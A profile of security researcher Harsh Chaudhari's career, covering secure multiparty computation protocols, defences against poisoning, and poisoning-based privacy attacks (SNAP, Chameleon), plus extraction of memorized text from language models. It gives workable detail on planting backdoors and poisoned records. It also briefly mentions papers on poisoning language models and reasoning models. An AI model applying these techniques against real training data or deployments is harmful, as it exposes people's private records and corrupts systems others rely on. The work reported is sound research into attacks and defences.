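# Harsh Chaudhari: a research career from secure computation to poisoning attacks on language models

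## Education, posts and collaborators

Harsh Chaudhari studies privacy and security in machine learning. He started out in cryptography at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, where he designed protocols that keep data private while a model learns from it. In 2021 he moved to Northeastern University in Boston, where he has mostly studied attacks, especially how tampering with a model's data affects the model. Most of his papers since 2024 concern large language models, and he wrote several of them with researchers at Google DeepMind.

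Chaudhari's early work is based on secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a result on their combined data without showing that data to one another. For example, three hospitals could train one diagnostic model on all their patients' records without any hospital seeing another's.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data, or documents that a model consults, so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. For example, a seller might plant flattering reviews in the data behind a shopping site's recommendations. Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data or document store. If a model was trained on the records of an addiction clinic's patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

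Chaudhari's work on secure computation and his work on attacks are more closely related than they appear. MPC keeps the hospitals' records secret but doesn't ensure that they are true, so a dishonest hospital could submit false records without revealing them. On his homepage, in a text from his second year at Northeastern, Chaudhari described his earlier research as mainly MPC and his research at the time as designing attacks "to understand and mitigate threats to participating users".

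### From Bangalore to Boston

Chaudhari took a research master's at IISc from 2017 to 2020 under the cryptographer Arpita Patra. According to his CV, his thesis was titled "Privacy Preserving Machine Learning via Multi-party Computation" and he held a government scholarship for two and a half years. He spent the summer of 2018 at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, implementing multi-party computation (MPC) protocols and the building blocks they share. His work at IISc led to three papers, ASTRA, FLASH and Trident, which each present an MPC framework for machine learning.

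Chaudhari's name comes first on ASTRA and Trident, but in *Research*, his publication list up to 2022, he marks these two papers and a third as listing authors alphabetically, a common custom in cryptography. His first place therefore doesn't mark him as the main contributor, as it usually would in machine learning. The attack papers from Northeastern have no such mark, so his first place on those is better evidence that he led the work.

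Chaudhari first worked on attacks before Northeastern, as an intern at Walmart Labs in India from January to April 2020, while he was still a master's student. He studied data poisoning against recommender systems with differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no one person's data can change a system's output by much, and designers usually achieve it by adding random noise. Soumya Wadhwa, Saurabh Agrawal, Chaudhari and two others published the results of the internship that year at SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval. His interests in attacks and secure computation overlapped, as he also gave a talk at Walmart Labs in January 2020 on privacy-preserving machine learning with MPC.

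From May to July 2020 he returned to cryptography as an intern in the crypto group at IBM Research in Bangalore, working on efficient ways to train deep learning models privately. From September 2020 to April 2021 he was a data scientist at Myntra, an Indian online fashion retailer, where he modelled shoppers' tastes for its recommender systems. In November 2020, while at Myntra, he presented Greenwoods, written with Peter Rindal, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Greenwoods is a framework for training random forests (collections of decision trees that vote on an answer) on private data. The summer of 2021 is the only gap in the record.

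In autumn 2021 Chaudhari began a PhD at Northeastern's Khoury College of Computer Sciences under Alina Oprea. The following May he announced his selection for the 9th Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting in Germany between young researchers and winners of the main prizes in mathematics and computer science. In Raleigh in February 2023, he presented SafeNet, a defence against poisoning in private collaborative learning. In San Francisco that May, he presented SNAP, an attack that uses poisoning to extract statistics about a training set. His CV lists a Graduate Research Award and a doctoral thesis title, "Impact of Poisoning attacks on Machine Learning Models".

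### The Google DeepMind affiliation

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, October 2024) gives Chaudhari's affiliation as "Google DeepMind & Northeastern". *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, May 2025), which shows how bias from poisoned data can pass from one model to another that learns from it, also lists him under both institutions. A reader who came to Chaudhari through these papers could easily conclude that he works for Google.

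According to his CV, Chaudhari was a student researcher at Google DeepMind in London from July 2024 to April 2025, part-time for some of that period. His description of the project, "Understanding Injection and Propagation of Bias in Large Language Models (LLMs)", closely matches the second paper, and he gave a talk on the same work at the London office in November 2024. The paper appeared a month after the post ended. Its double affiliation most likely records where he did the research and isn't evidence that he still worked there.

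Two later papers list Northeastern as Chaudhari's only affiliation and give a Northeastern email address for him. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) appeared in January and describes an attack on models that write out their reasoning. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May and presents a benchmark for poisoning attacks.

The sources are less clear on whether he is still a student. His CV, which was online by March 2026, dates the PhD "2021-26", which could mean he has finished. But at the end of August 2026 Northeastern University's *Harsh Chaudhari* page still described him as a doctoral student, and Oprea's own page, *Alina Oprea*, listed him among her current students. Oprea's page is better evidence than a staff directory would be, because she evidently keeps it up to date. It includes the departure of a postdoctoral researcher, Anshuman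 Suri, in 2026, and she moves graduated students to a separate list with their first jobs. Patra's group at IISc, the Cryptography and Information Security Lab, also still listed him as a Northeastern PhD student in late November 2026, though he had left the lab six years earlier and its page may be out of date.

The 2026 in the CV therefore looks like an expected finishing date. Chaudhari may have defended his thesis since August, but no filed copy has turned up, nor has a Google staff page or a later paper with a Google affiliation. The record supports a ten-month student post at Google DeepMind, with a joint affiliation on the papers from that time, but does not confirm a permanent post there.

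### How the collaborations arose

At IISc, most of his co-authors came from Patra's laboratory. Ajith Suresh, who worked on all three MPC papers, earned his research master's and PhD there and now leads MPC research at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Megha Byali, a co-author of FLASH, was also one of Patra's master's students and later joined Apple.

Oprea's group had already done substantial work on poisoning when Chaudhari arrived. Oprea had joined Northeastern in 2016 after nine years at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company. By 2018 she and her student Matthew Jagielski had published, with four others, on how to poison regression models and how to defend them. The group had also begun to use poisoning to study privacy, which matters more for what Chaudhari did next. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and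 Oprea designed poisoning attacks to measure how private a standard training method is in practice. Roughly, differential privacy limits how much a few records can change the trained model, so if an auditor plants a few records and can reliably detect them from the model, the auditor's success rate puts an upper limit on how private the training can be. SNAP and Chameleon go further by using poisoning to make models leak more, and Chameleon combines it with membership inference.

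Jagielski and Chaudhari share an adviser and have written several papers together. Jagielski finished his PhD in 2021, the year Chaudhari started, and went to Google Research about three years before Chaudhari went to Google. The two released SafeNet with Oprea in 2022.

Giorgio Severi overlapped with Chaudhari for almost three years. Severi worked on Chameleon and on Phantom, an attack on language models that look things up in a document store. In July 2024 he completed his thesis under Oprea, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, and then went to work at Microsoft. John Abascal, a co-author of SNAP and Phantom, joined in the same autumn as Chaudhari. According to Ullman's *Students* page, Abascal is advised by both Oprea and the privacy theorist Jonathan Ullman, which is probably how Ullman came to work on SNAP and Chameleon. Nothing suggests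 that Ullman also advises Chaudhari.

The link to Google DeepMind probably came through more than one person. Jagielski was one, and Oprea may have been another, since she spent the academic year 2022–23 on sabbatical at Google Research. Phantom, from 2024, had among its authors three doctoral students from Oprea's group, Jagielski, and Milad Nasr and Christopher Choquette-Choo, who were both at Google DeepMind that October. By the time of the memorization paper, Chaudhari had connections of his own. He was its only author from Northeastern, and all but one of the others were at Google or Google DeepMind.

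Those colleagues have since scattered. The affiliations on three papers, fifteen months apart from first to last, show how quickly:

| Researcher | Hayes and colleagues, October 2024 | Chaudhari and colleagues, May 2025 | Chaudhari and colleagues, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh Chaudhari | Google DeepMind and Northeastern | Google DeepMind and Northeastern | Northeastern |
| Jamie Hayes | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
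| Matthew Jagielski | not an author | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| Milad Nasr | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| Ilia Shumailov | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | AI Sequrity |

All five and Oprea worked on both later papers. Most of the group had shared an employer, and they kept collaborating after they no longer did. *Thought-Transfer* is therefore not a Google DeepMind paper, although Hayes still worked there. Its second author, Ethan Rathbun, is one of Oprea's current students, and another author, Hanna Foerster, was at the University of Cambridge.

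Chaudhari has also worked regularly with Ali Naseh, Yuefeng Peng and Amir Houmansadr. With Oprea, and usually with Suri, they have written about membership inference against document stores, attackers who use public model leaderboards to spread malicious models, and identifying the anonymous image generators on such leaderboards. Naseh is the first author on most of these papers, which suggests that Chaudhari joined the work rather than led it. He also seems to have joined rather than led *PoisonForge*, whose first author, Luze Sun, began a PhD with Oprea in autumn 2025. Cristina Nita-Rotaru, who runs a security laboratory with Oprea, also worked on *PoisonForge*. She was Jagielski's other adviser and had worked on Phantom.

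### A namesake in the databases

A search for Chaudhari in a bibliographic database is likely to return papers that are probably not his. One database entry, *Harsh Chaudhari*, lists at least 24 papers from 2019 to 2026 under a single researcher identifier. Three of them are about processing Marathi, a language of western India. Two are versions of the same work, a collection of social media posts for training software to identify the names of people and places, and the third is a study of how best to split Marathi words into pieces for that task.

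The Marathi papers date from 2023 and 2024, when Chaudhari was a doctoral student in Boston publishing on poisoning and privacy, and they have no apparent connection to his other work. Neither his CV nor Oprea's detailed list of her group's publications mentions any work on Marathi. His own publication list stops in 2022, so it would not include them. The most likely explanation by far is that a different Harsh Chaudhari wrote them, which the affiliations on the papers could confirm.

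The total of 24 also counts SafeNet and the memorization paper twice each, as a preprint and as a conference paper. Without those repeats and the Marathi papers, 19 works remain. Adding Greenwoods and *PoisonForge*, which the entry omits, would bring the count to 21.

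## Secure computation for private machine learning

In ASTRA, FLASH and Trident, the three frameworks that Chaudhari helped design at IISc, data owners such as hospitals or banks hire three or four servers to run the cryptography. The owners split every number in their data into shares, random-looking pieces that reveal the number only when enough of them are combined. The servers compute on the shares, and only the people entitled to the result combine the final shares.

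All three designs assume that at most one server is corrupt. A semi-honest server follows the protocol but tries to work out secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious server may also break the protocol, for example by sending false messages or none at all. Guarding against a malicious server takes extra checks, and designs differ in what happens when a check fails. Under the weakest guarantee, security with abort, the malicious server may get the result while everyone else gets nothing. Fairness means that either everyone gets the result or nobody does. Under guaranteed output delivery, the honest parties get the correct result whatever the malicious server does.

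### Multiplying hidden numbers

Servers can add two hidden numbers without exchanging messages, because each server adds its own shares. Multiplication, however, requires messages, and machine learning consists largely of multiplications, so the traffic per multiplication has a large effect on speed. Cryptographers measure this traffic in elements, which are whole numbers of a fixed size, typically 64 bits.

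The IISc protocols hide a number x behind a random number r_x, its mask. The masked value m_x = x + r_x looks random to anyone who doesn't know r_x. With m_y = y + r_y for a second number, the product expands as follows:

xy = (m_x − r_x)(m_y − r_y) = m_x·m_y − m_x·r_y − m_y·r_x + r_x·r_y

The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. If the limit is 16 and x = 3, r_x = 9, y = 5 and r_y = 6, the masked values are m_x = 12 and m_y = 11. The four products in the formula are 132, 72, 99 and 54, which wrap round to 4, 8, 3 and 6. The sum 4 − 8 − 3 + 6 is −1, which wraps round to 15, the product of 3 and 5.

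The last term, r_x·r_y, contains only masks, so a server can compute it before any data arrive. In *ASTRA*, Chaudhari, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) assign this step to one of their three servers, the distributor. They write λ_x for r_x and γ_xy for r_x·r_y, and their limit is 2^32 or 2^64 instead of 16. The distributor has the masks but never receives the masked values. The other two servers, the evaluators, have the masked values, but each holds only one of the two shares of every mask, so neither can recover the data.

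In the example, suppose the evaluators hold 2 and 7 as their shares of r_x, 10 and 12 as their shares of r_y, 13 and 9 as their shares of the prepared product, and 3 and 5 as their shares of 8, a fresh mask for the answer. The first evaluator computes −12·10 − 11·2 + 13 + 3 = −126, which wraps round to 2. The second computes 12·11 − 12·12 − 11·7 + 9 + 5 = −75, which wraps round to 5. They exchange the results and add them to get 7, which is what the true product plus its mask, 15 + 8, wraps round to. The answer stays masked and ready for the next multiplication, and no server has seen x, y or their product.

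### ASTRA, FLASH and Trident

To protect against a semi-honest server, ASTRA's servers send one element per multiplication before the data arrive (the offline phase) and two afterwards (the online phase). An earlier three-server protocol by Toshinori Araki and colleagues sent three, all online. The total is the same, but ASTRA sends less while the user is waiting for an answer.

A malicious server could corrupt the result in two ways. An evaluator could send a false number in the final exchange. To detect this, the evaluators send the distributor their inputs under a second mask, and the distributor repeats the calculation and returns a short fingerprint of the answer for comparison. The distributor could also prepare a false product, which the servers check offline against a random multiplication known to be correct. These checks raise communication to 21 elements offline and four online.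 The best earlier protocol sent 12 and nine, so ASTRA sends more in total but has a faster online phase. ASTRA also provides fairness, because the servers commit to their shares of the output before anyone reveals one.

ASTRA's speed advantage depends on the network. When Chaudhari and colleagues placed the servers in South East Asia, northern Europe and the United States, ASTRA processed about 1.5 times as many operations per second online as the protocols it improved on. On a local network, the gain was at most 5%. Only the two evaluators exchange data for most of the online phase, so they can use the fastest of the three connections. This doesn't help when all connections are equally fast. For predictions, ASTRA handled 1.02 to 2.93 times as many queries as ABY3, a three-server framework by Payman Mohassel and Peter Rindal. ASTRA was built only for predictions from simple, already trained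 models.

A protocol that guarantees fairness can still let a corrupt server stop the service. Byali, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *FLASH* that such a server could make every query fail until the model's owner lost money and its clients' trust. They added a fourth server to guarantee the output. Two servers always hold a copy of any value that a third one needs, and both send it. If their messages disagree, the receiver and the remaining server can infer that one of the senders is corrupt. Because at most one server is corrupt, they can also infer that they themselves are both honest.

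FLASH needs 12 elements per multiplication, about half as many as the previous four-server protocol with guaranteed output. Its larger advantage is in dot products, which multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. FLASH needs 12 elements for the whole dot product, however long the lists are, while ABY3 needs 21 for every entry. For an image of 784 pixels, ABY3 would need 16,464 elements.

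On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, FLASH made linear regression predictions at 1,390 times ABY3's rate on a local network and 125 times over the internet. For a binarized neural network, a compact kind for low-powered devices, the gains were 277 and 24 times. Chaudhari's master's thesis, which is based on FLASH, gives a slightly different overall range of 11 to 1,395 times. ABY3 offers only security with abort, so FLASH is safer against disruption as well as faster, but it needs a fourth server and requires three of the four to be honest.

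*pMPL* (2022) objects that FLASH and a later framework, SWIFT, guarantee the output of a disrupted computation by handing the work to a server that the others have identified as honest, which then sees other people's private data. Koti, Pancholi and colleagues (2020) answered an earlier version of this criticism in *SWIFT*, arguing that a corrupt server can always send what it knows to an honest one, so avoiding the handover gives no clear extra protection. Their point holds if the corrupt server chooses to leak, but a data owner may still prefer a protocol that never requires an honest server to see the data.

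*Trident* (Chaudhari, Rachuri and Suresh, 2019) also used four servers but settled for fairness, and extended the approach from prediction to training. The servers store a fraction as a whole number whose last digits stand for the fractional part, and each multiplication doubles the number of those digits. Training involves long chains of multiplications, so the numbers soon outgrow the size limit unless the servers trim them regularly. In ABY3, trimming adds three elements to the online communication for a multiplication and requires a slow circuit offline, whereas in Trident it adds nothing online.

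For each multiplication, Trident's servers send three elements offline and three online. Trident improved on a four-server protocol by Dov Gordon and colleagues, which also sent six elements but four of them online. Trident's fourth server can stay off for most of the online phase, which reduces the cost of renting servers. In training on MNIST over a local network, Trident was 81 times as fast as ABY3 for linear regression and 68 times as fast for a neural network. Over the internet, it was only two to three times as fast. The paper reports its largest training gain as 187 times in the abstract and 252 times in the introduction, so the MNIST results are a better guide. Chaudhari and colleagues had to implement ABY3 themselves for the comparison, as the *ASTRA* team had done.

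Patra's group soon improved on these designs. SWIFT guarantees the output with only three servers, and its four-server version is as fast as Trident and twice as fast as FLASH. *Tetrad* (Koti, Patra and colleagues, 2021) cuts the communication for a multiplication to five elements and the number of servers active in the online phase from three to two. It performed up to six times better than Trident in tests, and it has versions with guaranteed output that support training. Trident's abstract now refers readers to Tetrad as the improved version.

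| Framework | Servers | Guarantee against a malicious server | Elements per multiplication (offline + online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 3 | Fairness | 21 + 4 |
| FLASH | 4 | Guaranteed output | 6 + 6 |
| Trident | 4 | Fairness | 3 + 3 |
| SWIFT | 3 or 4 | Guaranteed output | 3 + 3 |
| Tetrad | 4 | Fairness | 2 + 3 |
| Tetrad, robust versions | 4 | Guaranteed output | 2 + 3 or 3 + 3 |

### SafeNet: voting instead of inspecting

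These guarantees concern only the servers, so a dishonest data owner can still submit poisoned data. Many defences against poisoning search the training data for suspicious records, but under MPC nobody can read that data. The servers could in principle run such a search on the hidden data, though most of these defences work only against particular attacks or kinds of data.

After moving to Northeastern, Chaudhari took up this problem. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) began by measuring its severity. They divided images of the digits 1 and 7 among 20 owners and let one owner plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever the input contains a trigger. The trigger was a white pixel in the top left corner, meant to make the model read a 1 as a 7. With standard MPC training, the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker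 wanted, was 100%. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 99%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

In SafeNet, each owner trains a model on its own data and sends the servers shares of the model and of a small set of test examples. The servers pool the examples, measure every model's accuracy on them without seeing the models or the examples, and exclude models that score below a threshold. The remaining models vote on each prediction. A malicious owner can submit any model but has only one vote. In the test with digits 1 and 7, the backdoor's success rate was 0% even with nine of the 20 owners poisoned.

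The vote also shows how secure each prediction is. If the leading answer has c₁ votes and the runner-up has c₂, the prediction withstands any attack by up to ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1 owners, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, a vote of 14 to 6 is safe against three malicious owners, but a fourth could produce a tie.

Chaudhari and colleagues also proved a bound for accuracy in general. If there are m owners and each honest model is wrong with probability at most p, the vote is probably right as long as fewer than m(1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)) owners are bad. For 20 owners and an error rate of 20%, that allows seven bad owners. The proof assumes that honest models make mistakes independently, which is optimistic, since models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same difficult cases. The weakness shows in an attack on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, that targeted images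 that were already hard to classify. One bad owner out of ten succeeded on 32% of these images, compared with 100% under standard MPC training. Some of those successes were probably mistakes the models would have made anyway.

Voting recovers much of the benefit of pooling data. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 72% for a single owner's model to 83% for the vote. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it rose from 54% to 63%, close to the 65% from training on all the data together. But the guarantee weakens quickly on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, only 52% of predictions were both correct and safe against one bad owner, and 40% were safe against two.

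Because the owners train their models outside MPC, training a neural network was 39 times as fast as with an existing four-server framework. But predictions took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers must run every model. When all owners start from the same public model and retrain only its last layer, most of that extra time disappears.

The more serious drawback arises when the owners' data differ. If one hospital sees mainly children and another mainly elderly patients, their models will often make different predictions, and a few bad votes can then decide the result. SafeNet coped with moderate differences in the experiments. In the most extreme setting, where each owner held examples from only a few categories, the models averaged 17% accuracy on the pooled test examples and the protection failed. The researchers advise against using SafeNet in such cases, although owners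 with very different data often have the most to gain from pooling it. The owners can at least see the low accuracy before they rely on the system.

### UTrace: finding the responsible owner

If poisoned data does get through, the next best thing is to find out who supplied it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this without revealing anyone's data. It starts when a user reports a suspicious mistake by the finished model. Evan Rose of Northeastern led the work, and Chaudhari and Oprea were co-authors.

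UTrace relies on gradients. A training example's gradient shows how the model's internal numbers should change to fit that example better. If an example helped to cause the mistake, its gradient should point in much the same direction as the gradient for the mistake itself. During training, the servers save compressed gradients for every example at several checkpoints, so the owners can delete their data afterwards. For a training example z and a mistake e, the score is

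s(z) = Σ_t η_t · cos(g_t(z), g_t(e))

where g_t is the gradient at checkpoint t, η_t is the size of the training steps at that point, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. An owner's score is the average of its k highest-scoring examples, with k = 32 working well for several attacks on CIFAR-10. An average over all of an owner's examples would hide the poison when the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls, is very low. The servers publish only the owners' scores, because scores for individual records could help someone carry out membership inference.

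An earlier tool, Camel, estimates how the model would behave without each owner's data and checks whether the mistake goes away. That works if only one owner submitted poisoned data, but if two owners submit the same poisoned data, removing either owner's data leaves the other's copy in place. UTrace avoids this problem because an example's score doesn't depend on how many copies exist.

Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks, mostly with ten owners of whom one to four were guilty. For a standard backdoor on CIFAR-10, UTrace identified at least 95% of the guilty owners and accused at most 0.02% of the innocent ones. It was much weaker against Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent, two attacks that make tiny changes to training images but leave their labels correct. Against Witches' Brew, it identified a lone guilty owner half the time and identified none when there were four. Even then, a guilty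 owner always ranked first, so an investigator would know whom to investigate first but would lack grounds for an accusation. Against Sleeper Agent, the method of removing each owner's data did better than UTrace.

With protection against a malicious server, UTrace took three to four minutes to trace one mistake on CIFAR-10 over a local network and more than six hours over a simulated internet connection. Preparing the saved gradients took 1,372 hours, or about 57 days, though Camel's preparation took twice as long. UTrace also assumes that the people who report mistakes are honest, since a false report could frame an innocent owner. An attacker who knows the method might find poison whose gradients don't resemble those of the mistake it causes. Rose and colleagues left this possibility for future work.

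## Attacks that reveal training data

A trained model can reveal facts about its training data to people who never see that data. Training fits the model to its records, so it is usually more confident about them than about similar records outside the training data. Its confidence also reflects how common each kind of record was in that data. Anyone who can query the model can look for these effects. MPC doesn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the trained model's outputs.

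The effects are often too faint to use, but an attacker who contributes training data can strengthen them. The attacker adds records with false labels, which shift the model towards a wrong answer. Genuine records of the same kind reduce this shift, so its size shows how many of them the model learned from. Chaudhari and his co-authors used this method first to measure the size of a group and then to detect a single record.

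### Measuring a group

In property inference, the attacker works out a statistical fact about a whole training set. For example, a company could query a competitor's model to learn the demographics of the competitor's customers. In *SNAP*, Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022) treated this as a choice between two hypotheses, such as whether women in sales make up 1% or 3.5% of the training records. Their attacker can add some training data and see the model's confidence scores. The attacker also knows the model's design and has data similar to the training set, but can't see the training set itself or inside the model.

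Suppose the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and most women in sales earn less. The attacker adds records of women in sales with the label changed to "more". Let p be the poisoning rate, t the group's share of the genuine data and π the share of the group with the usual label. In theory, poisoning multiplies the model's confidence in the usual label by

tπ(1 − p) / (tπ(1 − p) + p)

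If π is 0.9 and p is 0.4%, this factor is 0.69 when the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.89 when it makes up 3.5%. A confidence of 90% would fall to 62% in the first case but only to 80% in the second. The formula assumes that the model's confidence matches the label frequencies in its training data. Real models match them only approximately, but the measurements were close to the theory's predictions.

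To find the dividing line, the attacker trains up to four shadow models for each hypothesis. These stand-ins for the real model are trained on the attacker's own data plus the poison. Their confidence scores form two bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and poisoning narrows the curves and moves them apart. The attacker sets the dividing line between the curves, queries the real model about many members of the group, and accepts the hypothesis that most of the scores support.

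Chaudhari and colleagues tested 18 properties on four datasets: two sets of US census records (Adult and Census), a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and photographs of celebrities. On Adult, by poisoning 0.4% of the training data, the attack could tell 1% from 3.5% in the sales example with 96% accuracy. For groups that made up more than a tenth of the data, it needed about 5% poisoning to reach 90% accuracy, but poisoning only a subgroup, such as unmarried white men instead of all white men, reduced this to about 1.5%. With eight poisoned records, the attack could detect whether a rare group was present at all with 95% accuracy.

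The best earlier attack, by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues, also used poisoning but needed hundreds of shadow models and another model to interpret them. In a test of whether women made up 30% or 50% of the Census data, with 3% poisoning, SNAP was right 91% of the time and the earlier attack 57%. SNAP was also 56.5 times as fast, taking 13.6 seconds instead of 768.2. The accuracy comparison favours SNAP because it used the model's confidence scores, while the earlier attack used only the model's labels. When both used only labels, SNAP still led by 98% to 70% on this question, but by only 100% to 97% on the share of Black people. The researchers also chose the poisoning rates in the label-only tests to suit SNAP.

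SNAP can estimate a group's share without being given two candidate figures. It starts at 50% and repeatedly halves the range. Without poisoning, it estimated that construction workers made up 32.6% of the Census data. With 1% poisoning, the estimate was 3.1%, close to the true share of 3.0%. Estimates for large groups were rougher.

The attacker must choose the group before training starts, since the poison has to match it. The models were also small, mostly networks with two hidden layers. Accuracy fell by at least 17 percentage points in networks with six layers, which overfitted the data.

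### Detecting one record

Many services give a decision without a confidence score. A bank, for example, may tell applicants only whether they can have a loan. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied membership inference in this label-only setting.

They judged attacks by the true-positive rate (the share of members the attacker identifies) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker wrongly labels as members). An attack that does slightly better than guessing for everyone may be useless in practice, whereas one that identifies a few people with near certainty does real harm.

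Truth Serum, an earlier attack that uses the model's confidence scores, poisons the training data with mislabeled copies of the target record. On CIFAR-10, eight copies per record raised the true-positive rate from 16.2% to 91.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But when Chaudhari and colleagues added the same poison to an existing label-only attack, its true-positive rate fell from about 1% to zero.

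With no poison, the model usually gives the right label whether or not the genuine record was in the training set, and with too much poison it gives the wrong label in both cases. The attacker needs an amount in between, at which the model labels the record correctly if it was trained on that record and incorrectly if it wasn't.

In a simplified model of training with two labels and k poisoned copies, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(k/τ)) without the genuine record and 1/(1 + e^((k−1)/τ)) with it, where τ is the randomness of training. The genuine record in effect cancels one poisoned copy. If τ is 0.5, one copy gives chances of 12% without the record and 50% with it, which helps the attacker tell the two cases apart. With three copies, the chances are 0.2% and 1.8%, so the attacker almost always sees the wrong label either way. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best possible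 true-positive rate is 9% with no copies, 21% with one, 15% with two and 6% with three.

The right number of poisoned copies differs from record to record. A typical picture of a car has many similar pictures supporting its label, so it may take several poisoned copies to change the model's answer, while an unusual picture may need none. Chameleon sets the number separately for each record. The attacker trains eight shadow models without the target record and adds poisoned copies until the models' average confidence in the right label falls to 15%. This step doesn't need shadow models trained with the record, because their confidence falls more slowly. The average was 3.5 copies per record for GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, 1.4 for CIFAR-10, and 0.6 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories compared with CIFAR-10's ten.

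A single label is weak evidence, so the attacker also queries the model with slightly altered versions of the picture, chosen because shadow models respond to them much as they do to the original. The share of wrong answers replaces the missing confidence score. This takes 64 queries per record, compared with about 2,500 for the best earlier label-only attack.

| Dataset | Earlier attack, 0.1% false positives | Chameleon, 0.1% false positives | Earlier attack, 1% false positives | Chameleon, 1% false positives |
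|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.04% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02% | 29.6% | 3.6% | 52.5% |

The percentages in the table are true-positive rates. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would correctly identify about 525 members and mistake ten non-members for members. Much of the gain comes from choosing the amount of poison separately for each record. On CIFAR-10, giving every record the same number of copies identified at most 8.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The poison lowered the models' ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the owner would have little reason to suspect an attack.

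Most of Chameleon's computation goes into training the shadow models, 80 of them in the full CIFAR-10 attack. A version with 16 still found 15.8% of members. The attack can't work on a model that someone else has already trained. The researchers left effective label-only attacks without poisoning as an open problem.

### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy should help against Chameleon because it limits any one record's influence. A number called ε sets the limit, and smaller values are stricter. Chaudhari and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack's true-positive rate fell from 22.6% without differential privacy to 6.1% at ε = 100 and zero at ε = 50. The formal guarantee at ε = 50 is very weak, so a better attack might still succeed.

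Private training lowered the model's accuracy from 84.3% to 57.6% at ε = 100 and to 49.4% at ε = 4. Most of the loss came from using private training at all, since tightening ε from 100 to 8 lowered accuracy by less than three further points. A model owner who has accepted the initial loss may as well choose a fairly strict privacy setting.

Differential privacy doesn't offer the same protection against SNAP. It is designed to hide individuals while letting people publish statistics about a group, and the group's share of the data is one such statistic. In tests on two properties, Chaudhari and colleagues found that SNAP still succeeded against models trained with differential privacy. They suggested limiting each user's queries or using defences against poisoning, but left a thorough test to future work.

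### Text that language models memorize

SNAP and Chameleon concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. The largest classifier Chameleon attacked had about 138 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Language models can leak data more directly, by reproducing passages from their training text, even without poisoning.

Developers often test for such memorization by giving a model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a training document and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50. They usually use greedy sampling, which picks the most likely token at every step. This always produces the same output, so one query is enough to test each document.

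Hayes and colleagues, including Chaudhari, then jointly affiliated with Google DeepMind, showed that this test misses text that ordinary use could reveal. In one example, the model got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct 37th token second. Greedy sampling chose the top-ranked token and never returned to the original text. Many services instead pick at random among the more likely tokens. When the researchers sampled from the 40 most likely tokens, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage.

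If p_z is the chance that one query reproduces passage z, the chance that n queries all fail is (1 − p_z)^n. To obtain the passage at least once with probability p, a user therefore needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

With p_z = 0.162, the formula gives 3.9 queries for an even chance and 13.03 for a 90% chance, which the user must round up to 4 and 14. To measure the risk without running those queries, the researchers feed the real passage through the model once and multiply together the probabilities of each correct token.

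They tested 10,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, which were in the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models. For the version with 2.8 billion parameters, the greedy test found 1.3% of the passages, while repeated sampling could eventually find 9.04%. For the version with 12 billion, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Repeated sampling needed 40 queries on the 12-billion version to find more passages than the greedy test, each with 90% probability, compared with 150 on a version with one billion parameters.

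The greedy test can also overstate the risk. For the 2.8-billion version, it counts about as many passages as a user would have an even chance of extracting with 17 queries per passage. A company's model may leak less than the published figure suggests if the company limits repeated queries. The test can rank models wrongly too. Pythia's one-billion version scored as riskier than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

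A model might produce a passage by chance if given enough attempts, so the researchers repeated the test on emails that Pythia had not seen. Even after 500,000 queries, it would reproduce only 0.3% of them with 90% probability, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Memorization is therefore the best explanation for nearly all of the matches. But the rates may not hold for other training text, and a standard legal notice counts the same as a private phone number. The rates also apply only when the user already has the passage's opening.

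Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) later applied the measure to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A. Feder Cooper had also worked on the original measure, but Chaudhari was not involved in the book study. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the chance that a model would generate the second half of the window when given the first.

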